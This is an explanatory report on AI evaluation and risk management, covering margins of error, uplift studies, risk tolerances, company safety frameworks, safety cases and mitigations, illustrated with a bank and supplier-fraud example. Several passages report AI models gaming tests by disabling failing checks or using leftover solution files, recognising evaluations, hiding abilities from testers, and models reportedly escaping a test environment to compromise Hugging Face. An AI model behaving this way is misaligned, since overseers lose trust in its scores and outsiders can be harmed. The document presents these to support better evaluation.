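Scores can also overstate ability because models sometimes find the answers online, discover solution files left in the test environment, or disable the checks that would have failed them. The network suggests cutting off internet access where the task does not need it, isolating the test environment, and using another model to scan transcripts for cheating. It also suggests that evaluators keep full logs and read some transcripts themselves, especially of failures, because an average score does not show whether a model lacked an ability, misunderstood the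 instructions, or refused to answer.

### Working out the margin of error

Suppose the bank did its tuning on other questions and kept all 200 for the final score. If the questions are independent, the 95% margin of error on a score of 90% is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 0.042, or about 4.2 percentage points.

The true figure plausibly lies between 85.8% and 94.2%. If the bank requires the lower end of this range to be at least 85%, the assistant passes.

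Some of the bank's 200 questions are probably related, however. Suppose it chose 40 charges and wrote five questions about each. An assistant that misreads the entry for overdraft fees is likely to get several of the five questions about those fees wrong, so each extra question about the same charge adds less information than a question about a new one would. Statisticians measure how closely the answers in a group are related with a within-group correlation, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong.

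With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 200 questions give about as much information as 67 independent ones. The margin grows by a factor of √3, from 4.2 points to about 7.2, and the range becomes 82.8% to 97.2%, so the assistant now fails the bank's rule even though its answers are the same.

Adding questions about new charges reduces the margin more than adding questions about the same ones. Five more questions about each of the same 40 charges would double the test to 400 questions but cut the margin only to 6.9 points. Even an unlimited number of questions about those charges would leave it at about 6.6. Doubling the number of charges to 80, with five questions each, would also bring the test to 400 questions but would cut the margin to 5.1. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly argues that adding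 tasks does not always fix rankings of AI agents.

Following good practice on tuning can leave too few questions for a precise final score. If the bank had only 200 questions and kept 50 for the final score, which is within the International Network's suggested range, the margin of error would be about 8.3 points for independent questions and 14.4 for groups of five. The network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set usually matters more. It recommends using power analysis to calculate, before the test, how many questions an evaluator needs to detect a difference of a given size.

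An evaluator also has to decide what the score is meant to measure. In AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the particular questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The bank cares about generalized accuracy, because customers will ask questions that aren't among the 200 in its test.

Repeating a test helps much more with benchmark accuracy. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 200 questions are independent, and that the assistant always gets 170 right, always gets 10 wrong and gets the other 20 right half the time, so its average is 90%. The table shows the 95% margins, in percentage points, if the bank runs the test once or ten times.

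| What the score estimates | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 200 questions | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy on all similar questions | 4.2 | 3.6 |

A supplier could truthfully report the 0.7-point margin, and a buyer could easily read it as applying to customers' questions. Similarly, NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond shows that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

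NIST also demonstrates an approach that few AI evaluators use, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In a simple version, each AI system has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance *p* of a correct answer follows from the gap between them:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty.

In a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a system with an ability of 2.2 has a 90% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, and a 77% chance on a question of difficulty 1. Evaluators fit the model to all the answers together, treating the questions as a sample from a larger population. In NIST's GPQA-Diamond comparison, the GLMM gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods, with narrower margins of error. The GLMM requires more assumptions, although evaluators can check some of them against the data. A small bank with one AI assistant could reasonably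 use the simple average and correct for groups of questions.

The larger benefit may be diagnosis. NIST describes two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one with word problems about simple tables and one on whether logical statements are valid. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each. On the table task, the models' results were fairly consistent when a question was repeated, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic task, results varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question.

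The bank would treat these patterns differently. If the assistant always gets the same few charges wrong, staff can correct those entries. If it gets any charge wrong one time in ten at random, a customer who asks the same question five times has only a 59% chance of getting five correct answers, and staff have no particular entry to correct. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy is not enough and that reliability should be an objective of evaluation in its own right.

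### Carrying results over to real use

A statistically sound score may still apply only to test conditions. Test questions are usually tidy, while customers misspell words, change the subject and leave out the type of account they have. The International Network therefore recommends making prompts, interaction style and difficulty as close to real use as is practical. It also treats the choice of summary figure as part of the test design, because an average describes typical performance, while a worst-case figure may be more useful for a risk assessment.

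Evaluators can test how much conditions affect results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) had models answer the same prompts repeatedly, in different modalities and with or without search. The analysis measured accuracy, consistency and how often paired answers disagreed, and accounted for the relationship between answers to the same prompt. The bank could similarly run its 200 questions with and without access to the live price list. If the score changed sharply, a test of the model alone would be poor evidence of how the finished assistant performs.

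A model's situational awareness, which the Berkeley profile covers, can also lead it to behave differently in tests than in real use. The network asks evaluators to report any transcript in which a model mentions that it is being evaluated and to discuss how this might affect the result, though a model may notice the evaluation without mentioning it.

Public benchmarks also risk contamination, which NIST can reduce by keeping its questions secret. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that grades models on data available nowhere else (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). AITE will initially focus on large models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing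 AI models. Secret questions make memorised answers much less likely and let NIST compare models on equal terms. They do not prevent escapes, and they would not show how a model performs with the bank's prices and customers.

In AI 200-2, NIST tries to cover real-world outcomes. An organisation follows a four-stage method to design its own assessment, which NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon. The system goes through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. To test the assistant, the bank might hold one event in which software asks the 200 questions and another in which volunteers try to resolve a disputed fee. It could then compare the scores with the volunteers' understanding of what they owed.

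This approach suits a bank better than a benchmark alone because a customer can misunderstand a correct answer. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) recommends the draft to leaders who rely on checklists and warns that a passing score can mislead. But the flexibility, as with the AI RMF, makes it hard to compare results between banks.

### Measuring what people can do with AI

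A benchmark usually tests a model alone, but many harms and benefits depend on what a person does with it. SP 2400-801 addresses this with practices for evaluating uplift. In a typical uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differ much in skill, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

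In one such experiment, reported in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied 573 consultants. They gave the treatment group ChatGPT and training in its use, then set both groups data science tasks outside their expertise. ChatGPT could not solve the tasks by itself, but the consultants who used it scored higher than the control group on three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. When the treatment group later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the researchers found no evidence that they did any better.

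A benchmark would have recorded ChatGPT as failing those tasks, yet people with some general ability did better with its help. An evaluator who assumes that a model can help a criminal only with dangerous tasks it can complete alone would therefore underestimate the risk. But the tasks here were harmless office work, and the effect may differ in size for fraud or weapons.

Uplift studies need many participants. In the supplier fraud example, AI raised the share of employees who believed a false request from 20% to 30%. Researchers would need nearly 300 employees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A study with 30 in each group would usually miss the difference, and a careless reader could take the result as proof that AI had no effect.

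Well-designed studies can also fail because people's habits change. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's first study, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source software developers 20% slower. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools that August, but more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made AI's benefit look smaller than it was.

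METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so the researchers could not reliably measure how long each task took. Becker and colleagues concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal and began redesigning the experiment.

A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned every participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

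This design removes one reason for refusing to take part, since nobody has to work without AI. It measures the marginal effect of a newer model over an older one, but it can't measure how much either model adds to unaided work, which an estimate of cumulative risk would need. The study used a single task with an easily measured result, so it provides little evidence about work where quality is harder to judge.

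Researchers have begun to turn this experience into standards. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about the validity problems of uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework with four kinds of validity. To apply it to the fraud study, researchers would ask whether the difference between groups is larger than chance would explain, whether AI caused it, whether believing a message is a good measure of fraud, and whether volunteers behave like busy accounts clerks. A fifth principle covers transparency and repeatability, which would help other researchers find problems like those at METR.

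### Whether to standardise now

Test methods are changing quickly, and a standard could lock in a poor one. NIST addressed this concern in its 2025 outline for a high-level standard on AI testing by proposing a general framework without prescriptive methods. It cited the pace of development and "the extent of flux" in the field. The industry association TechNet supported that choice in its *Comment on NIST Zero Draft for AI TEVV* (2025). METR's experience is good evidence for caution. If a regulator had required METR's 2025 study design, companies might still be using a method that METR's own researchers had found unreliable.

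Without common methods, buyers and regulators cannot use test results. Suppose one supplier reports a score of 94% for its assistant and another reports 90%. The first may have used easier questions, tried 20 prompts and counted the best of five attempts. A bank choosing between them can't tell which product is better, and it has to choose before the science of testing matures.

The International Network's guidance helps to separate what evaluators can standardise now from what they can't.

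| Recommended practice | Question still open |
|---|---|
| Balance the number of questions and trials against cost | Whether evaluations that use less computing power are good practice |
| Keep full logs and record all settings | What evaluators with little money should do first |
| Report any sign that a model has recognised a test | How to measure recognition that the model does not express |
| Read transcripts for unintended refusals | How to prevent such refusals reliably |

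Most of the practices on the left concern records and reporting, and would remain useful even if every benchmark changed next year. The statistical methods are also mature, since survey researchers have corrected for grouped answers for decades. A standard could require each report to define the construct and state the number and grouping of questions, the attempts allowed, the settings, how tuning questions were kept separate from final questions, and the margin of error. Both suppliers could then report in the same form, and the bank would at least know when their scores were not comparable.

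The objection is much stronger against a compulsory benchmark or a permanent pass mark. Models can saturate a benchmark within a few years, and developers have an incentive to train for any test that decides whether they may sell a product. A shared test with secret questions is less rigid, provided someone replaces the questions regularly. Where no shared test exists, the bank could put its own 200 questions to both assistants under the same conditions. It would learn more from that than from the suppliers' published scores.

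## Deciding how much risk to accept

Someone in the organisation has to compare the results of tests and estimates with a limit. In the supplier-fraud example, AI probably adds two successful frauds a year, at $1 million each, but the true number could be as low as 0.4 or as high as six. If the tolerance is three additional frauds a year, the central estimate is within it but the upper estimate is not, so the decision depends on exactly how the tolerance is worded and who has the authority to apply it.

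### Four forms of tolerance

The easiest risk tolerance to write is a qualitative statement, such as "we will not release a model that makes serious fraud much easier". A board can agree on it without data, and it can cover harms that nobody knows how to quantify. But directors who vote for the same statement may have different ideas of what "serious" and "much" mean. A concrete scenario leaves less room for such differences. For example, Meta includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams among the outcomes it must strive to prevent (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

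A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers action. For example, a developer might decide to verify the identity of anyone who wants to send messages in bulk if its model's messages fool at least 25% of employees in a controlled study, compared with 20% for messages written without AI. It can run this test before release, when nobody has yet lost money. In their comments to NIST, Schuett and colleagues argued that developers should not decide on deployment by comparing an estimate of harm with a limit on harm, and they also asked for guidance on capability thresholds. Their caution is understandable when the upper estimate of fraud is 15 times the lower one. But ability is only a proxy for harm. The same model does less damage if companies start phoning suppliers before they pay, and more if criminals triple their attempts, but its test score doesn't change.

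A numerical risk limit sets how much harm is acceptable over a given period, such as three extra frauds a year. The organisation can add together risks expressed this way, and outsiders can see when it relaxes the limit. However, the limit is only as useful as the estimate of the risk, and for rare or unprecedented harms that estimate may be little better than a guess.

British safety law uses a fourth form, the rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An organisation must adopt a safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a check on bulk senders costs $200,000 a year and prevents one fraud every two years, which saves $500,000 a year. The developer should adopt it even though the central estimate is already below three. It could refuse a safeguard that costs $3 million a year and prevents one fraud in ten years.

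ALARP pushes developers to keep reducing risk after a system has met its limit. On its own, it would permit a very dangerous system if the risks were expensive to reduce, so British regulators normally combine it with a ceiling on risk. Developers also have an incentive to overstate the cost of reducing risk, perhaps by counting the months of lead they would lose to a competitor.

### Which figure has to meet the limit

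The three experts' estimates in the fraud example amount to 0.4, 2 and 6 extra frauds a year. If the experts are equally credible, four reasonable rules give different answers.

| Rule | Result for the fraud estimate | Against a limit of three |
|---|---|---|
| The central estimate must be within the limit | 2 | Pass |
| The average estimate must be within the limit | 2.8 | Pass |
| The upper estimate must be within the limit | 6 | Fail |
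| The chance of exceeding the limit must be 10% or less | About 33% | Fail |

The central estimate is reasonable for small, frequent harms that an organisation can put right, such as a misquoted bank charge. But it gives the organisation no reason to reduce its uncertainty, since a developer with a range of 0.4 to 6 passes as easily as one that has narrowed its range to between 1.8 and 2.2. The upper-estimate rule gives a developer a reason to pay for better evidence, because a study that brought the top of the range below 3 would turn a failure into a pass. Its weakness is that one very pessimistic expert could block a useful product.

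The upper figure seems the better choice for supplier fraud, because a loss of $1 million could ruin a small company that had no say in the model's release. The developer might still be able to release the model by starting with a quarter of the intended users. That would cut the upper figure to 1.5 if fraud fell in proportion, and the developer could use the trial to narrow the range.

The rule also needs to specify a time period. If the true average is two extra frauds a year, chance alone will produce four or more in about one year in seven. A limit on the long-run average would allow for such years, but a limit on each year would not.

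Once the remaining risk meets the rule, someone has to accept it, and NIST's MAP 1.5 leaves the organisation to decide who. That person needs the authority to refuse, and their bonus should preferably not depend on the launch. The record should show which figure the decision was based on and which events would reopen it, such as a rise in attempts.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with parts of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones on the European market. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about five to 15 companies.

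The chapter requires a company to write down and justify its acceptance criteria. For each systemic risk, the company normally defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company also outlines the mitigations each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

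The company then judges each risk, and the overall risk, with a safety margin that allows for three sources of error. In the fraud example, the model might improve after the assessment, perhaps because someone connects it to email. The testers might have failed to draw out its full ability. Criminals might find a way round the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the company must take measures before it proceeds, which can include withholding, restricting or recalling the model. It must then assess the risk again.

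The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin and gives no figure. Supplier fraud on this scale would hardly count as a systemic risk, but the arithmetic is the same. With a central estimate of two and a limit of three, one company might add a tenth, get 2.2 and pass, while another might double the estimate to four and fail.

But unlike two organisations using the AI RMF, both companies would have to explain their margins to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. They would also have to describe how they made the decision and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. The AI Office sees every signatory's framework without redactions, so it could notice that one margin was much smaller than the rest. The comparison will be harder if one company expresses its risk as a percentage and another as "moderate", which the Code permits.

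### Company frameworks in late 2026

Leading AI companies also publish their own safety frameworks. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. Legislators have since passed laws that build on these frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and the advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with framework laws by August 2026.

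OpenAI's framework has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

Stelling and colleagues had noted that OpenAI described its security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring that added about 20% to computing costs. The threshold did trigger action, but OpenAI seems to have worked out much of its response when the model was already close to the threshold.

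Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon
- the ability to replace scarce experts in developing new ones
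- systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely
- automation of research, above all research on AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans alongside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. In earlier versions of its policy, it committed to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

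In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects to this change, saying that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it would not keep. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally.

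Both sides have a point, but when a company's risk tolerance depends on its competitors, small additions to risk can build up, as with the ten successive models in the fraud example. Anthropic guards against this partly through its approval process. Normally the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. When the case rests largely on the risk that other companies already create, the board and a separate body of trustees must also approve it.

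### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that even a numerical test can be hard to apply. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which saw the private version, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97.

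METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. No one can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from two, and a rule with any real safety margin would already have triggered.

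An early version of Anthropic's policy included a numerical margin, a buffer of six times a model's scale, but in 2024 the company admitted that its methods could not confidently predict that far ahead. In February 2026 it added that ruling out its research threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like", according to the policy's change history (Anthropic, 2026).

The current policy allows for expected as well as observed acceleration, which can serve as another kind of margin. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Acting on a forecast gives a company time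 to prepare, but outsiders can't check the decision if, as here, much of the evidence for the forecast is secret.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded 12 company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Two researchers produced the first scores and two others reviewed them. The overall score gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for the two areas most relevant to deciding how much risk to accept.

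| Company | Overall | Analysis and evaluation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
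| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% | 75% |

No company scored as high as 25% for defining its risk tolerance. xAI came closer than most to a numerical tolerance, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither stated what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them.

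These grades are based only on documents, so a company with good private practices scores badly if its framework is vague, and a company can score well by writing firm commitments that it then ignores. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results its framework had promised. The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which grades wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

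SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, and disclosed this. The scores are partly out of date, since they cover Anthropic's policy before the February rewrite. The finding on tolerances is probably more reliable than the exact ranking, because it holds for all 12 companies.

### Safety cases

A company that reaches a threshold needs a way to justify going further. Schuett and colleagues recommend a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. For advanced AI, Stelling and colleagues describe three usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

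In the fraud example, the main claim might be that the model, with checks on bulk senders, will add no more than three successful frauds a year. Three smaller claims could support it: that criminals will keep making about 200 attempts, that no more than 3% will succeed, and that the developer will notice within a month if either figure changes.

A reviewer would check whether the main claim follows from the smaller ones. It does here, because 3% of 200 attempts is six frauds, two more than the four expected without AI. The reviewer would then look for the assumption with the least room for error. The limit allows seven frauds in total, so at a 3% success rate the case fails if criminals make more than 233 attempts, only about a sixth more than the 200 assumed.

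The evidence needs similar scrutiny. A study of a model without email access provides little information about a version that can send its own messages. The reviewer should also consider how doubts add up. If each of the three claims has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is only 73%. Whoever writes a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe, so a good reviewer tries to build the strongest case that it isn't.

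Anthropic's Risk Report has this kind of structure. Its section on misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. Anthropic also lists weaknesses, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report includes a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes but is not independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

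Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers to judge whether a report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and whether its redactions are reasonable. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Anthropic may be right, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't repeat its analysis.

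### Who should set the limit

Companies know their models best and can revise a limit quickly. They also profit from a release, while much of the harm may fall on other people. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and hardly any mentioned outside advice or public input. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

It can also be hard for outsiders to tell who is responsible for what inside a company. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

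Some company leaders want governments to make more of this decision. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports Dario Amodei's view that regulators should treat advanced models like cars, aeroplanes or drugs, and block those that fail high safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits and speed limits, though he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. OpenAI has suggested shared limits for all developers but has left the exact threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A shared limit would remove much of the competitive disadvantage a developer faces when it is careful and others are not.

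But government decisions can be as opaque as company ones. ARI complained in August 2026 that the US administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Developers can't design a model to meet a limit they haven't seen, and the public can't judge whether it is too strict or too lax.

Aviation and nuclear power show how public limits can work. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one accident with core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate such low aircraft failure rates from the known failure rates of parts and the use of backups that seldom fail together, rather than by testing an aircraft for a billion hours. AI developers have no comparable failure rates, and because every copy of a model shares the same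 flaws, one copy can't serve as an independent backup for another.

Stelling and colleagues add that older industries learned gradually from accidents, whereas some AI harms could be irreversible. AI abilities can also improve suddenly, and a model might hide them from testers. AI developers can therefore adopt aviation's institutions, such as independent checks and clear authority to refuse, much sooner than they can adopt its figures for acceptable risk. The grades fit this view, since the best existing practices combined would earn 75% for governance but only 39% for analysis and evaluation.

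When harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk, the public has a strong claim to decide how much is acceptable. Few people could say whether a persuasion threshold should be 25% or 30%, but legislators or a citizens' panel could weigh how much fraud to tolerate in return for a useful product. It would therefore be sensible for the developer to set technical thresholds and for a public authority to set the ceiling on harm to outsiders. In the fraud example, a financial regulator would set the limit at three and require the upper estimate to meet it. The developer would have to make its case to an independent reviewer, and the bank could still set a stricter limit for services it offers its own customers.

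## Choosing mitigations and checking that they work

An organisation has to decide what to do about any risk that exceeds its limit. The bank's assistant shows a customer's account details to a fraudster once in a million conversations, or about 1.2 times a year, but the board will accept only one disclosure in ten years. The bank therefore needs to cut this risk by about 92%.

### Avoid, transfer, accept or reduce

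The surest option is to avoid the risk by cutting off the assistant's access to account records. Suppose 5,000 of its 100,000 monthly conversations involve those records, and passing each one to the call centre costs $6. Avoidance would cost $30,000 a month, six times the expected loss from disclosures. Avoidance makes more sense when the harm could be catastrophic or when few customers would miss the feature.

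The bank could transfer part of the risk by buying insurance or by signing a contract that makes the supplier pay. Either would protect it from a loss it might struggle to absorb. But the board's limit is on the number of disclosures, and neither would change that number.

Accepting a risk is reasonable when it is within tolerance. This one is 12 times over the limit, so accepting it would mean the board had changed its tolerance, and the board should record the change.

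The remaining option is to reduce the risk. Suppose that requiring a second login before the assistant opens any records stops 90% of disclosures. The bank would then expect about one every eight years, slightly more often than the limit allows. Adding software that scans answers for personal data and catches 80% of the remaining disclosures would reduce the rate to about one every 42 years, provided the two measures fail independently.

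The scan also blocks some harmless answers. If it interrupts 1% of all conversations by mistake, 1,000 customers a month go to the call centre instead, which costs $6,000. That is more than the bank was losing to disclosures before it added the scan. Scanning only the 5,000 conversations that involve records would give the same protection for $300. To find the cheaper design, the bank has to know how often the scan misses a disclosure and how often it blocks a harmless answer.

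### The range of mitigations

Published lists of mitigations seldom contain such figures, but they show how many options there are. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including NIST's Generative AI Profile, the Berkeley profile and a draft of the EU's Code of Practice. It sorted all but 16 of them into four categories, with 23 subcategories.

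| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategory | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125) | A named manager can suspend the assistant |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering (38) | The assistant can open only the logged-in customer's records |
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127) | Staff repeat the error test before a new model goes live |
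| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44) | The bank tells customers what the assistant often gets wrong |

Only about one mitigation in eight is a technical safeguard. The largest subcategory, testing and auditing, lowers risk only if someone acts on the results. Staged deployment and protections against conflicts of interest have just eight entries each, but Saeri and colleagues caution that a measure's frequency does not show its importance or how many organisations use it. Two government documents, NIST's profile and a 2023 British paper, supplied 45% of the entries, so the counts partly reflect how finely those documents divide their advice.

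A bank could use the taxonomy to spot a gap, such as a plan made up entirely of policies and reports. It would be less useful for choosing between two measures, because four of the 13 documents did not link their mitigations to risks, and Saeri and colleagues did not assess effectiveness, cost or how measures interact. They also found that widely used terms such as "red teaming" can mean different things to different people, so two companies that both report red teaming may have taken different actions.

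Knowing where a measure acts also helps to identify who can apply it. In the supplier fraud, the developer could leave collections of scam messages out of the training data and train the model to refuse requests for fake invoices. Software around the model could flag messages written to look as if they came from a known supplier. The developer could also control access by verifying the identity of bulk senders, and could give a manager outside the sales team the power to suspend the service. Businesses themselves could phone their suppliers before paying.

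*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that someone who has a model's weights may be able to get round many of the measures applied at deployment, so those measures depend on keeping the weights secure. The paper also recommends "societal readiness" measures, which keep severe harm difficult even for people with AI help, partly by using AI to strengthen defences. The phone call has a similar advantage because it works whichever model the criminals use, but the developer cannot force thousands of businesses to make the call.

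### The mitigation objective in NIST AI 800-1

Objective 5 of AI 800-1, NIST's draft on misuse, covers mitigation before deployment. Under the first of its three practices, Practice 5.1, the developer implements safeguards in proportion to the risk and gathers evidence that they work before relying on them. Under Practice 5.2, the developer estimates the residual risk of each planned deployment, taking into account how many people will have access and how much access they will have.

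If the risk is still too high, under Practice 5.3 the developer considers changing or delaying the deployment, for example by adding safeguards, taking more time to improve the estimate, or releasing the model to fewer people. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests leaving a margin of safety, because criminals continue to learn after release. It suggests a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks but does not specify a size. Finally, the developer records its basis for deciding that the risk is within its tolerance.

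This sequence is sensible because the developer decides whether to deploy after seeing the evidence. A developer that has already announced a launch date will find it much harder to conclude that its safeguards are inadequate.

Appendix B of the draft lists six groups of mitigations and ways to implement each. The measures range from filtering biological data out of the training set to halting development. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that their effectiveness varies widely and that some have drawbacks for cost, transparency, researchers' access or users' privacy. But it gives these warnings for the list as a whole, so a developer can't learn from the appendix which measures work well or which ones reduce users' privacy.

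Good guidance would answer four questions about each measure. The table sketches some answers for the six groups in Appendix B.

| Measure | Risk it suits | Evidence to ask for | Cost or side effect | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve training | Narrow dangerous knowledge, such as biological sequence data | Tests of the model with and without the measure | Legitimate users lose some abilities | The harmful skill is also an ordinary one, such as writing a convincing email |
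| Detect and block misuse | Requests with recognisably harmful content | Share of harmful requests missed and of harmless ones blocked | Less privacy, and annoyed customers | Harmful requests look ordinary, or nobody updates the detector |
| Limit access | Dangerous features that few people need | Share of applicants wrongly accepted and wrongly refused | Some researchers and small firms lose out | An approved user turns malicious, or someone steals the weights |
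| Release in stages | Risks that are hard to measure in a laboratory | Incidents per user at each stage, against a limit set in advance | Delay | Early users differ from later ones, or harm appears slowly |
| Work with other organisations | Harm that has to pass a checkpoint outside the model, such as a payment | Fall in completed frauds | Much of the cost falls on others | The other organisations have no reason to take part |
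| Stop development | Risks that nothing else brings within tolerance | An estimate of residual risk with every other measure in place | All the benefits of the model | A competitor releases an equivalent |

With answers like these, a developer worried about fraud could see that filtering the training data is a poor choice, because a model that can write a persuasive business email can also write a persuasive fraudulent one. Filtering might work well against a biological risk that depends on specialised data.

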